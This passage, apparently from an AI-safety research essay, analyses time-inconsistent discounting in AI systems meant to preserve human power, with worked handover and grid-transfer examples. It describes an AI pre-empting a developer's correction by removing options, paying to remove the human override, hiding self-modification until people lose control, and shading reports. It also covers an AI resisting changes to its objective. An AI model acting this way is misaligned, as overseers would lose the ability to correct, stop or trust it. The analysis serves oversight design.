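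The procedure also shows how an AI could become sophisticated without anyone intending it. A system that keeps a record of its past projects and uses it to forecast what it will do may learn to allow for its own changes of plan. If a designer chose a naive planner because it would be indifferent to correction, the planner could gradually lose that indifference in this way.

### Whether foresight helps people

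Kleinberg and colleagues study agents that must finish a task and want to keep their costs down. They prove that if a sophisticated agent counts present costs b times as heavily as later ones, its total cost is at most b times the lowest possible, however long the task. The cost to a naive agent has no such limit. The water-system AI has b = 2, and its worst equilibrium costs people 19 units, less than twice the minimum of 10.

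The proof works backward from the end. Suppose the limit holds for every situation that could come next. The agent scores each option by adding b times the immediate cost to the later cost it correctly expects. If it took the first step of the lowest-cost plan, the later cost would by assumption be at most b times the minimum, so the score would be at most b times that plan's total cost. The score of the step the agent chooses is no higher than this, and the step's true cost is no higher than its score.

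If an agent overestimates its bias, believing it to be b′ when it is really b, its total cost is still at most b′ times the minimum. If it underestimates its bias, its cost can grow exponentially, as a fully naive agent's can.

The water-system AI behaves the same way. When it believed that its β would be 0.55 instead of 0.5, it never handed over. If it instead believes that its β will be 0.45, it expects to be willing to hand over only on dates five years apart. It hands over in any year when the next of those dates is at least four years away, so it does so by year 3 at the latest. A designer unsure how biased an AI will be should prefer that it overestimate its bias rather than underestimate it, at least when the costs are immediate.

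Foresight can still make a particular outcome worse. In an example based on one of Kleinberg and colleagues' constructions, an AI with b = 2 can prepare a handover this year, which reduces human control by 10 units. It can then finish the handover next year, which reduces control by 1 more unit, or the year after, which reduces it by 1.9. Or it can do nothing now and carry out an emergency handover later, which reduces control by 21.8 units.

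The naive AI expects preparing to lead to a total loss of 20 + 1 = 21 by its present weights, so it prepares. Next year it puts off finishing, because a later loss of 1.9 is less than twice the immediate loss of 1, and people lose 11.9 units in all. The sophisticated AI foresees this delay and puts the weighted total for preparing at 21.9, so it chooses the emergency handover, and people lose 21.8 units. People lose less under the naive AI because its mistaken optimism led it to prepare.

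When benefits are immediate, foresight can be far more damaging. Suppose an AI can transfer control once, in any of five years. Because operators gain experience, the transfer's value to people rises each year, from 1 unit in the first year to 1.9, 3.6, 6.9 and then 13.0. The AI gives present gains twice the weight of future ones.

In year 3, the sophisticated AI would take the 6.9 units, which count as 13.7, instead of waiting for 13.0. Knowing this, in year 2 it would take the 3.6, which count as 7.2, instead of waiting for 6.9. The same reasoning applies in each earlier year, so it takes the 1 unit in year 0. A naive AI keeps expecting to wait for the 13.0 but takes the 6.9 in year 3, so people get 6.9. Kleinberg and colleagues' guarantee that a naive agent of this kind gets at least half of the best possible total doesn't extend to sophisticated agents, whose share can be exponentially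 small.

Third, when a sophisticated agent can decline a project, it never starts one that it will later abandon, but increasing the reward can deter it from starting. Suppose a project to restore human control takes 3 units of effort to begin. The AI can finish it a year later with another 3, or a year after that with 5, and it counts present effort double.

- If finishing is worth 9 units, the AI knows that it would never pay the 5, which would count as 10 when the time came. It would therefore finish promptly. Starting seems to cost 6 + 3 = 9, so it starts.
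- If finishing is worth 10, it would be willing to pay the 5 in the end, so it would put off finishing. Starting now seems to cost 6 + 5 = 11, so it doesn't start.
- If finishing is worth 11, it starts again, and finishes late.

If the objective of a sophisticated, time-inconsistent AI gives moderately more weight to human control, the AI could become less willing to restore that control. Designers might expect any increase to make it more willing.

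### What an observer can infer

A sophisticated AI's choices can be hard to distinguish from those of other planners. Suppose an AI spreads a fixed stock of fuel over three years, and each year's contribution to human control is the logarithm of the amount of fuel used that year. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, a naive AI uses half the stock now and plans to use a quarter in each of the next two years. The next year, it instead uses a third of the original stock, leaving a sixth for the last year.

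A sophisticated AI uses the same amounts. It knows that it will divide the remainder unevenly, but because value is logarithmic, this lowers the remainder's value by a fixed amount, whatever its size, so the AI has no reason to leave more or less. Hernández and Possamaï credit Pollak with solving the logarithmic case for both kinds of agent in 1968. An AI with calendar weights of 3, 2 and 1 on the three years would also use these amounts, without any inconsistency. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei give general conditions under which naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same plan, one that a single unchanging objective could also have produced.

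In other cases, no set of weights can explain what a sophisticated agent does. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent with unusual weights that can take 4 units now. If it doesn't, it gets 1 unit now and chooses next year between 3 units at once and 1 unit followed by 3 the year after. It currently gives the three years weights of 2, 1 and 2, so the three options are worth 8, 5 and 9. But next year it will give the two remaining years weights of 3 and 1, and it will take the 3 units at once (9 against 6). The agent foresees this, so it takes the 4 units now, because 8 is more than 5.

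If the tempting 3 units were only 1, the agent would follow the longer path next year, so it would pass up the 4 units now. Making an option worse can therefore change the agent's choice even when it wasn't going to take that option. An agent that maximised a weighted sum would not react like this unless its options happened to tie. Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that consistent planning is not equivalent to maximising a weighted sum with different weights. An overseer who assumed that an AI maximised a weighted sum and tried to work out the weights from its decisions could find that no weights fit.

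The overseer could learn more by asking the AI what it will do. A naive AI would say it will use a quarter of the fuel next year, and a sophisticated one would say a third.

### Announcements, updates and successors

A sophisticated AI keeps to the policy it announces, as long as its forecasts of its own weights are right. If the water-system AI says it will hand over in year 2, people can start training operators. If it says it won't start the grid transfer, they know straight away that they need another route, instead of finding out after the preparation has disrupted their work. A naive AI lacks this advantage because its honest announcements can be wrong every year.

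But Lattimore and Hutter note that a sophisticated agent must know exactly which discount weights it will use at every later date. An AI system must therefore know how retraining and changes to its objective will affect those weights. If another model will take over the project, the AI must also know how that model will plan.

In the earlier case, a developer changes the grid AI's γ from 0.9 to 0.5 after year 0. A sophisticated AI that expects the change won't start the transfer, because it would cancel the transfer in year 1. If it is unsure, it should start as long as it thinks the probability of the change is below about 90%, because people lose only 1 unit from the preparation and the completed plan is worth 8.9. If it starts and the change comes, people lose that 1 unit, as they would with a naive AI.

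Knowing a successor's weights may not be enough to predict its choices when there are several equilibria. Suppose the water-system AI follows a schedule with handover dates in 2030 and 2034, and announces a handover in 2030. In 2029, a developer replaces it with a new model that has the same weights but follows a schedule with dates in 2028 and 2032, so the new model waits until 2032. The announcement was wrong even though both systems are sophisticated and neither miscalculated its own schedule. Developers could prevent this by giving each model its predecessor's schedule and requiring the model to follow it.

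### Steering later choices

A sophisticated AI may also try to change its later choices. Even without a commitment device, it can act now to change the options it will have later.

In the grid transfer, the AI cancels because the disruption of 16 units in year 1 slightly outweighs the gain. Suppose that extra preparation would use up 1.5 units in year 0 and reduce the disruption to 14. By year-0 weights, the 2-unit reduction is worth only 1, so it doesn't justify the extra preparation on its own. But with a disruption of 14, finishing would be worth −14 + 15 = +1 in year 1, so the AI would finish. The whole plan is then worth −2.5 − 7 + 10 = +0.5 by year-0 weights, which is better than doing nothing. The sophisticated AI therefore does the extra preparation to change its own later decision. A naive AI wouldn't, because it assumes that it will finish anyway.

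This kind of steering benefits people, but other kinds could harm them. Suppose the AI could let the old control software lapse, so that people would lose 3 units if the transfer were cancelled in year 1. Finishing (−1) would then be better than cancelling (−3), and the AI could start the transfer without any extra work. But people would also find it harder to cancel if they had good reason to, and a careful measure of human power would include this as a loss. The AI would still accept the loss if the loss's year-0 value were less than 1, because completing the transfer is worth +1.

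Gan and colleagues give an example in which steering does lasting damage, if we read its rewards as units of human control. An AI has γ = 0.1 for its first decision and γ = 0.8 from then on. It has three options:

- It can stay where it is, which gives people 4 units and leaves all the options open.
- It can begin a cycle that gives 0 and 10 units in alternate steps.
- It can move to a situation that gives 4 units now and 3 at every later step, and that it can never leave.

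If the first self controlled every step, it would stay forever. But it knows that its more patient successor would begin the cycle, which gives people nothing at the next step. By the first self's weights, staying is therefore worth only about 4.10, while the third option is worth 4.33. It chooses the third option, so people get 3 units per step forever instead of the cycle's average of 5. By the later self's weights, the cycle would have been worth about 22 and the third option's permanent result is worth 15, but the later self can no longer choose the cycle.

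In this example, the AI's weights change because γ changes, as they might when a developer corrects a system that was too short-sighted. The first self makes the correction useless by removing the options that the corrected AI would have chosen, without resisting the correction or interfering with its own settings. Everitt and colleagues' agent also protected its current objective through ordinary movements, by staying away from the user. Overseers who watch only for tampering with an AI's objective could miss this behavior, so they would also need to check whether the AI is removing options just before a planned update.

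## Precommitment: an AI that binds its later self

A sophisticated AI never starts the grid transfer, because it knows it would cancel in year 1. If it could guarantee in year 0 that its later self would finish, the plan would be worth +1 instead of 0. It would therefore give up almost 1 unit of present human control for a way to bind itself. A naive AI would give up nothing, since it already expects to finish.

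Strotz called this strategy precommitment. An agent precommits when it makes its later choices conform to its present plan, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for its later self if it deviates. For example, people accept poor returns from Christmas savings clubs to commit themselves to saving. Strotz was more puzzled that people don't precommit more often, which he attributed to uncertainty. People who are unsure what they will want, or what opportunities they will have, will also give something up to keep their options open.

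Penalties are awkward for an AI that cares only about human power, because only a loss of human power would deter it. In year 1, cancelling the transfer scores 1 unit higher than finishing it, so a penalty slightly above 1 unit is enough to deter cancelling, and the AI expects never to incur it. But some penalties, such as letting the old control software lapse, also harm people who stop the transfer for good reasons.

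### Resolute policies

Precommitment aims at what Skalse and Abate call a resolute policy. A policy is resolute if, after every possible history, no other policy would score higher by weights counted from the starting date. A resolute grid AI prepares in year 0 and finishes in year 1, because in year 1 it still weights the disruption at 1/2 and the gain at 1/3.

The resolute value of taking action a in situation s, t periods after the start, is

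Q(s, t, a) = E[w(t)·R + max V_{t+1}(s′)]

where R is the immediate reward and V_{t+1}(s′) is the value of everything from the next situation onward, with weights that start at w(t + 1). (Skalse and Abate's printed formula omits the factor w(t), but their own example requires it.) When t is 0, this is the naive planner's formula. A resolute AI that loses track of the date and sets t to 0 at every decision therefore becomes a naive planner.

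Skalse and Abate's example, read here in terms of human control, shows that the resolute action can depend on the date even when the situation is the same. An AI can give people 2 units of control now or 3 units a year later, and its weights are hyperbolic with k = 1. If it faces this choice at launch, the options are worth 2 and 1.5, so it gives the 2 units. If it faces the same choice two years after launch, the options are worth 2/3 and 3/4 when valued from launch, so it waits and gives the 3 units.

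Every task that is certain to end has a resolute policy, but Skalse and Abate prove that for some of these tasks the policy must depend on the date. An AI following such a policy would have to keep a record of its launch date through every restart and pass it on to any successor.

The definition describes what the AI does but not what would make it do so. Something outside the AI could restrain it, the AI could change its own objective, or it could keep to the plan without any restraint.

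### Outside restraint

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the standard example of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering toward them. He had his companions tie him to the mast and told them to resist his attempts to get free. The grid AI could similarly instruct a separate controller to complete the transfer and give up its own access to that controller.

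A notice period can also work. The encyclopedia describes a retirement scheme that people can leave only by giving a month's notice. If the grid AI had to give a year's notice to cancel the transfer, it would have to decide whether to cancel in year 0, when it still prefers to finish it. The rule could apply to the AI alone, so that people could still stop the transfer immediately.

In year 1, a bound AI would still rather cancel, and if people can stop the transfer, it can try to persuade them to. It wouldn't need to lie, because stopping really is better by its current weights. The AI in year 0 can foresee this. If its later self were certain to persuade the operators, preparing would lead to −1 and the binding would be worthless. So the AI in year 0 has a reason to limit what its later self can tell people, or to remove people's power to stop the transfer, and either would weaken human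 oversight.

### Rewriting the weights

Miller and Yampolskiy consider an AI that can edit its own objective. It starts with hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + t), where t is the distance from the present. To keep its later choices in line with its current preferences, it changes them to

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since the change. Suppose the grid AI does this in year 0. In year 1, m is 1, so the AI gives years 1 and 2 the same weights as it did in year 0, and it finishes the transfer.

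Which self's preference prevails depends on when the AI edits its weights. If it does so in year 1, after the preparation, m is 0 at that point, so it still cancels the transfer. The edit would prevent only later reversals.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a rational agent with inconsistent preferences must object to its later self's choices, because if it were content with them, its present objective would already rank them as best. They relate this to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's view that an AI would normally try to preserve its objective, but might change it to influence other agents' behavior. An AI with inconsistent preferences can regard its later selves as other agents.

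Miller and Yampolskiy also give six reasons why an AI might leave its weights alone, at least at first:

1. It may be unable to change them, perhaps because its creators prevented it.
2. It may not want to. Its objective might count such changes as bad in themselves, or the change might conflict with its other goals.
3. It may have other ways to bind its later self.
4. It may wait until people no longer control it, so that they don't discover that it can modify itself.
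5. The delay may cost too much. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AI racing to claim resources in an expanding universe, where a few nanoseconds' delay would put some of them permanently out of reach.
6. It may lack a reliable measure of elapsed time. Under relativity, a copy that travelled at very high speed would return having experienced less time, and could prefer different trade-offs from the original.

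A grid AI is unlikely to face the resource race or the fast-moving copy, but restoring it from a backup could cause the same problem as the copy. Suppose developers save the AI just after its edit and restore that version a year later. If m counts only the time the AI has been running, m is still 0, and the restored AI cancels a transfer that the original would have finished. Reading the date from an external calendar would prevent this.

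Designers can block self-modification, but this leaves the motive in place, and an AI that can't edit its weights may look for another way to bind its later self. Miller and Yampolskiy describe one method, in which the AI reduces its later self's intelligence, resources or information. The later self would know what its predecessor wanted, that their aims mostly agree, and that the predecessor was better at making decisions, so it might defer to the old plan. Miller and Yampolskiy warn that a less capable self may make poor decisions, and that the method fails if the later self could face more situations than its predecessor can give instructions for. For people who depend on the grid, this method could be worse than losing the transfer, because the weakened AI would be running everything else too.

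If an AI has never tried to change its weights, overseers have only weak evidence that it has no reason to, because it may be waiting for people to lose control.

### Keeping to a plan without restraint

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can carry out a plan because it adopted that plan, which he called resolute choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and David Gauthier hold that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns, which may differ from always choosing the action that best serves them. Judged by the year-0 weights, a grid AI that chooses the best action each year gets 0, while one that can be relied on to finish gets +1.

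The main objection to being resolute is that the agent has to act against its present preferences when nothing forces it to. In year 1, finishing is worth −1 to the AI and cancelling is worth 0. Being resolute was beneficial by the AI's year 0 valuation of the plan, but the AI no longer values the plan that way. Strotz likewise held that it is not rational to follow a plan merely because it was once the best.

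Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle sharpens the difficulty. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you would receive the money before it was time to drink, so you would then have nothing to gain by drinking. If you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that drinking is rational if it was rational to adopt the plan. According to the encyclopedia, there is no widespread agreement on this, and some philosophers treat the conclusion as a reason to reject Gauthier and McClennen's view.

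McClennen's model offers a partial answer. According to Adrian Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, it requires a plan that the agent can defend both when making it and when carrying it out. The single grid transfer fails this test because in year 1 the AI would rather never finish it.

A series of transfers could give the AI a reason to finish the first one. Suppose it can prepare a second, identical transfer in year 2. In year 1, the AI values finishing the second at −1/2 − 16/3 + 30/4, or about +1.67. If it will finish the second only if it finishes the first, then finishing both is worth about +0.67 in year 1, which beats abandoning both. But the AI has no such reason to finish the last transfer. If it can foresee that it will abandon the last one, it loses its reason to finish the one before, and so on back to the first.

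Piper argues that McClennen's idea extends beyond these practical justifications. If so, it would also apply to resolutions an agent would have made if it had considered the matter earlier. This would be troubling in an AI, because people would have no record of the resolutions it was following.

An engineer can easily write a program that computes a plan once and then carries it out, but that program in effect uses calendar weights from its launch date, so the sliding objective no longer describes its behaviour. If the sliding objective still selects each action, the AI cancels the plan. Resolute choice is a separate option only if the AI's decision rule gives some weight to having made a plan. Further training that scored each decision by the sliding objective would probably gradually remove that weight.

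The philosopher Michael Bratman also defends sticking to plans. According to the encyclopedia, he suggests in more recent work that there may be rational pressure to change one's present preferences to fit the plan. An AI that changed its preferences in this way would be modifying itself.

### What the AI would pay to shut people out

Suppose people stop the transfer in year 1 with probability q, for reasons unrelated to whether it will work. A binding can hold the AI to the plan while leaving people free to stop the transfer, or it can also prevent people from stopping it.

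If people remain free, the plan is worth +1 when they let it continue and −1 when they stop it after the preparation. The binding is worth

(1 − q)·1 + q·(−1) = 1 − 2q

The AI is trying to increase human control as it measures it, and by that measure a binding that shuts people out is worth 1. A binding that keeps the human override is worth 0.6 at q = 0.2, so the AI would give up as much as 0.4 units of present human control to remove the override. Once q reaches 0.5, the binding with the override is worth nothing, and the AI would give up as much as 1 unit for the one that shuts people out.

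The AI's calculation changes if people may know something that it doesn't. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the gain of 30 units will never appear, and that people would notice this in year 1 and stop the transfer. Otherwise they stop it with probability 0.2, as before. Removing the override is now worth −1 − 8 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5, and keeping it is worth 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.52. The AI would therefore keep the override, even if it didn't value people's ability to stop the transfer for its own sake. But an AI that wrongly gave this failure a probability of zero would still remove the override.

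### Does the override itself count as human power?

A defender of human-power objectives could reply that the calculation omits one form of power, the ability to stop the transfer, and that the AI should count removing that ability as a loss.

The reply works if the credit for the override is large enough. Removing the override gains the AI 2q, so keeping it must add at least 2q to the plan's year-0 value, which is 0.4 when q = 0.2. If the metric credits people only in year 1, when they can use the override, the credit must be at least 0.8 units, because year 1 has a weight of 1/2. A metric that also counts options people will have later would credit them in year 0 too, so about 0.27 units in each year would be enough.

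The required credit rises with q, so a fixed credit protects the override only when people are unlikely to use it.

Heitzig and Potham find a similar pattern in their analysis of a pause button. An enabled button adds 1 bit to a person's power, because the person can choose whether the robot is paused. While the robot is paused, the person loses d bits of power that came from its help. If the robot expects the person to pause it with probability p in each period, their approximation says that it prefers an enabled pause button to none when

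p · γ_r · d < 1

With γ_r = 0.99 and d = 10, p can be as high as about 10%. In the paper's numerical simulation of that case, the limit is about 1/11.

Their definition of long-term power implies a much stricter limit. The definition puts the level of power in an exponent, as in 2^(−ηP), whereas the proof raises the level itself to a power. Repeating the calculation from the definition, with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, gives

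p · γ_r · (2^d − 1) < 1

A robot that provided 10 bits of help (d = 10) would disable the button if it expected people to press it in more than about one period in a thousand (p > 0.1%). The limit is stricter because the metric gives so much weight to periods in which people have little power. The two formulas agree when d = 1 but diverge quickly as people come to depend on the robot.

These results hold for exponential weights, so an AI can have a reason to remove an override even if its plans are consistent. Inconsistency adds another reason, because the AI's later self might use the override to escape the plan. A designer who wants people to keep the override should make it a fixed constraint rather than rely on the metric assigning it a high enough value.

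### Whose evaluation should rule?

Precommitment settles a disagreement between two selves in favour of the earlier one. Strotz doubted that this has any general justification. He compared the problem to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides the yearly income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over. The brother in charge might set up an irrevocable trust to control his successors, but it is unclear why his wishes should outrank theirs.

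An AI's launch date seems an especially arbitrary date from which to weigh outcomes. Suppose a developer prepares the grid transfer by hand in year 0 and launches the AI in year 1. Launch-date weights are then 1 for the disruption and 1/2 for the gain, so a resolute AI cancels the transfer. The same AI would have finished the transfer if the developer had launched it a year earlier.

Strotz suggested letting people bind themselves if the binding began a couple of years later, because he trusted them to judge fairly between two distant dates. He was more worried about decisions that satisfy people immediately but leave them worse off later. Hyperbolic weights fit this reasoning. Two years before the grid transfer begins, the AI weights year 2 at 80% of year 1. The figure falls to 67% in year 0 and 50% in year 1. If a designer thinks the two years should count almost equally, the earlier evaluation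 is better.

When an AI plans with a look-ahead window, its later evaluation can be better than its earlier one. Suppose an AI has a ten-year window. In year 0, it can bind itself to a deal that will give people 1 unit of control in year 9 and take away 20 units in year 15. The loss falls outside its window, so it values the deal at +1 and would give up almost 1 unit to make it irrevocable. In year 9, its window would include the loss, and it would rightly refuse the deal if it still could. Whether an AI should be bound to its first plan therefore depends on whether its first weights were good. If a designer knows which weights are good, they can assign them to calendar dates from the start, and the AI won't need to bind its later self.

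New information raises a separate problem because real bindings are usually cruder than a complete resolute policy, which already allows for it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the gain from the grid transfer will never appear. An instruction to finish whatever happens is then worth −1 − 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, so this risk removes all its value. An instruction to finish unless the gain fails is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.

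Somebody has to judge whether the exception applies. Under its year-0 weights, the AI should finish if the gain will be more than 24 units, but under its year-1 weights the threshold is 32. If it learns in year 1 that the gain will be 28, it has a reason to report a figure below 24. People or a separate system should therefore make the judgement, and people can act on it only if they can still stop the transfer.

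The plan may also be wrong because the objective is wrong. An AI that edits its code to stop its weights from sliding could also stop developers from correcting them. In the earlier example, a developer changes an exponential AI's γ from 0.9 to 0.5, which turns a plan worth +8.9 into a loss of 1. If the AI plans around such changes and thinks this one has a 20% chance of happening, it would give up as much as 0.2 × 9.9, or about 2 units, to block it. Exponential weights remove the AI's motive to bind itself against the passage of time, but not its motive to resist correction. An AI that ignores future changes to its objective when it plans has neither motive.

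### Commitments made so that people can plan

A commitment can also increase a person's power without changing what the AI does. Suppose a robot is going to open the east gate at noon, and someone who wants to leave has time to reach only one of two gates. Without knowing the robot's plan, they pick a gate at random and succeed half the time. If they know the robot has committed to the east gate, they always succeed. With ζ = 2, this goal's contribution to the sum in their individual power rises from 0.25 to 1.

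Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this. They assume a robot that always takes the action it ranks highest, and one perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might take any action it has not ruled out and whose goals do not concern the commitment itself. Under these assumptions, the robot can do no better than to commit to the policy it would have followed without a commitment.

The proof compares the world with and without the commitment. The robot acts the same way in both, so the person can still achieve anything they could have achieved without the commitment. With it, they also know what the robot will do and can choose a better response. Their capability for each goal is at least as high as before, and so is every measure of power built from those capabilities.

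In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham instead have the robot assume that people expect the worst action it has not ruled out. They say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for realism. Each action the robot rules out can then make people more confident in acting.

The 2026 proof assumes that, without a commitment, the robot would follow the plan that scores best at the start. With hyperbolic weights, this can be false. If the grid AI could commit to any policy in year 0, it would commit to finishing, although it would cancel without the commitment. So a mechanism that lets an AI make reliable promises to people also lets it bind its later self.

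People can tell the two uses apart by simulating the AI at the later date without the commitment. If the simulated AI does what the commitment requires, the commitment only gives people information. The sophisticated water-system AI would be an example if it committed to one of its four possible handover schedules, because it would follow that schedule anyway once it expected to. If the simulated AI does something else, as the grid AI would, the commitment overrides its later judgement.

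Commitments of both kinds can leave people in control. A commitment binds the grid AI's later self if the AI cannot cancel it alone, so people can keep the power to release the AI. At q = 0.2, such a binding is worth 0.6 to the AI in year 0. If designers allow only this kind of binding, a sophisticated AI will still accept it and start the transfer, as long as it thinks people are less than 50% likely to stop the transfer.

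## Objectives under which replanning confirms the plan

An AI has no reason to constrain its later choices if its objective will rank the remaining options next year as it ranks them today. A designer can get this property by using exponential weights, by tying weights to calendar dates, or, when the AI averages over people, by letting each person's influence shrink at that person's own rate. Each method has drawbacks, and exponential weights do not always guarantee the property.

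### Eight axioms about time

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham assumed an exponentially discounted sum because it was tractable. In 2026, they derived one from eight axioms about how to combine P, the present power of all humans, over successive periods.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| T1 | The measure depends only on the sequence of values of P from now on. |
| T2 | The measure is continuous and rises whenever P rises in any period. |
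| T3 | If two futures have the same P in some period, their ranking does not depend on what that shared value is. |
| T4 | Adding a last period in which everyone has unlimited power changes nothing. |
| T5 | Putting the same opening period before two futures does not change their ranking. |
| T6 | Having a higher value of P first and a lower one second is better than the reverse. |
| T7 | Shrinking everyone's capabilities by the same proportion in every period does not change the ranking. |
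| T8 | If one person faces two unrelated one-step situations at once, the measures of the two add up. |

By a theorem of the economist Gerard Debreu, T1 to T3 imply that the AI ranks futures by a sum

f₀(P₀) + f₁(P₁) + f₂(P₂) + …

with a separate function for each position in the sequence. T4 keeps these functions the same however long the sequence is. So far they could have any relation to each other, so any weights would be possible.

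T5 removes this freedom by requiring the AI to rank futures the same way when every future gains an extra opening period. The extra period moves every later period back one place, so the AI now applies f₁ where it applied f₀, f₂ where it applied f₁, and so on. The shifted sum and the original can agree on every ranking only if one is a rescaled copy of the other, apart from constants that don't affect the ranking. The shifted functions must therefore equal the original ones times a single number γ. This gives f₁ = γf₀, f₂ = γf₁ = γ²f₀, and so on, which makes the weights exponential. Heitzig and Potham take this step from work Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960. T2 makes γ positive and T6 puts it below 1.

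T7 allows three shapes for f₀, and Heitzig and Potham choose the one that penalises uneven power over time. T4 already rules out the other two, because under them a last period of unlimited power would add unlimited value.

Hyperbolic weights violate T5. With k = 1, an AI prefers 3 units of control this year to 5 units next year, because their weighted values are 3 and 2.5. Adding an identical year before both options changes those values to 1.5 and 1.67, so the AI prefers the 5 units. Anyone who defends sliding hyperbolic weights has to explain why adding that year should change the AI's preference.

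A defender of calendar weights must reject T1 instead. T1 makes the sequence of power levels the only input, so the same sequence gets the same score in 2030 as in 2080, whereas calendar weights would score it differently. Once the measure can depend on the date, T5 also splits into stationarity and time consistency, two of the properties Halevy distinguishes. Calendar weights are always time consistent but usually not stationary.

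In a 1964 paper quoted by Millner and Heal, Koopmans and two colleagues explain that stationarity concerns only the ranking that guides present decisions and implies nothing about the ranking that will apply a period later. Heitzig and Potham's axioms yield consistent plans because T1 also makes the AI use the same measure at every date. Someone who agrees with Schwarz that stationarity has no intuitive appeal can therefore drop it and keep consistency, but only if the objective depends on the date.

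### The price of a constant factor

With γ = 0.99, each year counts for 1% less than the year before. Year 500 has a weight of 0.0066, so the AI would give up 150 units of human control in that year to gain 1 unit today. For the same gain, it would even give up 1 unit every year from year 500 onward, forever, because those losses add up to only 0.66 units after discounting.

Time consistency offers no protection here. An AI that plans such a trade for next year will still approve of it next year.

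A γ closer to 1 postpones the problem:

| | Year 50 | Year 500 | Year 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.0066 | about 10⁻²² |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.0067 |
| γ = 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Heitzig and Potham argue that their action rule discourages disempowerment even in the far future. The rule compares actions by the logarithm of their long-term totals. Delaying all consequences multiplies every total by the same factor, which subtracts the same amount from every logarithm and leaves the differences between actions unchanged.

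This is exactly right only if the years in between add nothing to the totals, which would require people to have unlimited power in those years. Suppose each year normally adds a term of 1 to the total, where lower is better, and a harmful action would double every term from year 500 onward. With γ = 0.99, the total is 100 without the action and about 100.7 with it, so the AI is almost indifferent between acting and not acting. If the doubling began at once, the total with the action would be 200.

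A designer could also drop T6, the impatience axiom, and set γ to 1. Equal weights are still exponential weights, so plans stay consistent, and totals stay finite because Heitzig and Potham's world model always ends. Weighting all periods equally also fits the view of the economist Frank Ramsey, who, as Millner and Heal report, called it "ethically indefensible" to discount future wellbeing.

They also report Koopmans's objection to very low discount rates, the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", in which the present generation saves all its income for its descendants. An AI could postpone human power in the same way. Suppose a handover gives people a one-off gain in control, and the gain grows by 0.02% for each year the AI waits. With γ = 1, or even 0.9999, the AI waits until the last year in its world model. Unlike the water-system AI, it planned to wait that long from the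 start and never changes its plan.

### Why exponential weights are not enough

An AI with exponential weights can still disagree with its own plan if ρ, the parameter for aversion to uncertainty, is not 1. As an earlier section showed, an AI that ranks whole plans by Heitzig and Potham's long-term measure can change its mind from one year to the next. In their design, the conflict can appear within a single decision, because the robot chooses actions based only on the value of the next state.

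Heitzig and Potham note that their measure satisfies a Bellman equation only if ρ = 1. A Bellman equation gives the value of a situation as this period's contribution plus γ times the expected value of the next situation, and most planning methods in reinforcement learning depend on it.

Suppose ρ = 2, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. This year adds a term of 1 to the total, and next year is the last. A lower term means people have more power. One action makes next year's term, x, equal to 1 for certain, and the other makes it 0.1 or 1.6 with equal probability.

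| | Certain | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term measure: average of (1 + 0.9x)² | 3.61 | 3.57 |
| Action rule: average of x² | 1 | 1.285 |

The action rule makes the robot more likely to choose the certain option, even though the measure ranks the gamble higher. With β_r = 10, where the robot's choices follow its scores fairly closely, it picks the certain option about 92% of the time.

Expanding the square in the first row to 1 + 1.8x + 0.81x² shows why. The 1.8x part rewards a low average, and the gamble's average is only 0.85. The action rule leaves out this year's term, so 1.8x disappears. Only x² remains, and it heavily penalises the bad result of 1.6.

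Suppose the robot will face the same choice in a year but can lock in the gamble today. It chooses today's action by comparing the possible values of next year's state, which include next year's term of 1. These values are 3.57 if it locks in the gamble and about 3.61 if it keeps the choice open. The robot tends to lock in the gamble because its later self would probably choose certainty, so it has a reason to bind itself even though its weights are exponential.

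Setting ρ to 1 removes the conflict. This year's term then adds the same amount to every option, so leaving it out cannot change the ranking. With the numbers above, the robot prefers the gamble by both standards.

The robot remains averse to uncertainty about people's power. If P is 0 for certain, the period's term is 1, and if P is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the average term is 1.25, which is worse. But η now controls both this aversion and the aversion to uneven power over time, so a designer can't make the robot avoid gambles while tolerating ups and downs over time.

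This drawback seems worth accepting, since other parts of the design also need ρ = 1. One is a safeguard Heitzig and Potham suggest against people depending too much on the robot. The robot plans as though it had a small chance of becoming corrupted and working against human power from then on. The calculation works backward from the value of the next state.

One way the robot could keep ρ = 2 and still have consistent plans is to remember the terms from past years and keep including them in the square. But a new robot without those memories would then judge the same gamble differently. In the example, a robot that remembers last year's term of 1 compares 3.57 with 3.61 and gambles, while a new one compares 1.285 with 1 and doesn't.

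The other way is to apply ρ one step at a time. The value of a situation is then this year's term plus γ times the root mean square of next year's possible values. The certain option scores 1.9 and the gamble 2.02, and the robot prefers certainty whenever it compares them. But it now cares about when it receives news, even news it can't use. Suppose next year's term will be 1, and the term for the year after is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The root mean square for next year is 2.23 if the robot will learn the result next year, and 2.31 if it will learn it only in the final year. The robot would therefore give up some human power to learn the result sooner.

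A smaller problem remains even with ρ = 1, because Heitzig and Potham's robot sometimes chooses worse-scoring actions as a safeguard. Replanning gives the same probabilities, so the robot keeps to its policy. But the long-term measure accounts for the robot's own randomness, so it rates states higher when the robot has lost its worse options. Suppose two actions lead to totals of 1 and 2, where lower is better, and β_r = 3. The robot picks the worse action a ninth of the time, for an average of 1.11, but the total would be 1 if it could pick only the better one. A robot that can restrict its later choices therefore has a reason to do so, which would remove the safeguard.

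### Weights fixed to the calendar

Calendar weights make a single system consistent whatever their shape, but two systems with the same design can still disagree.

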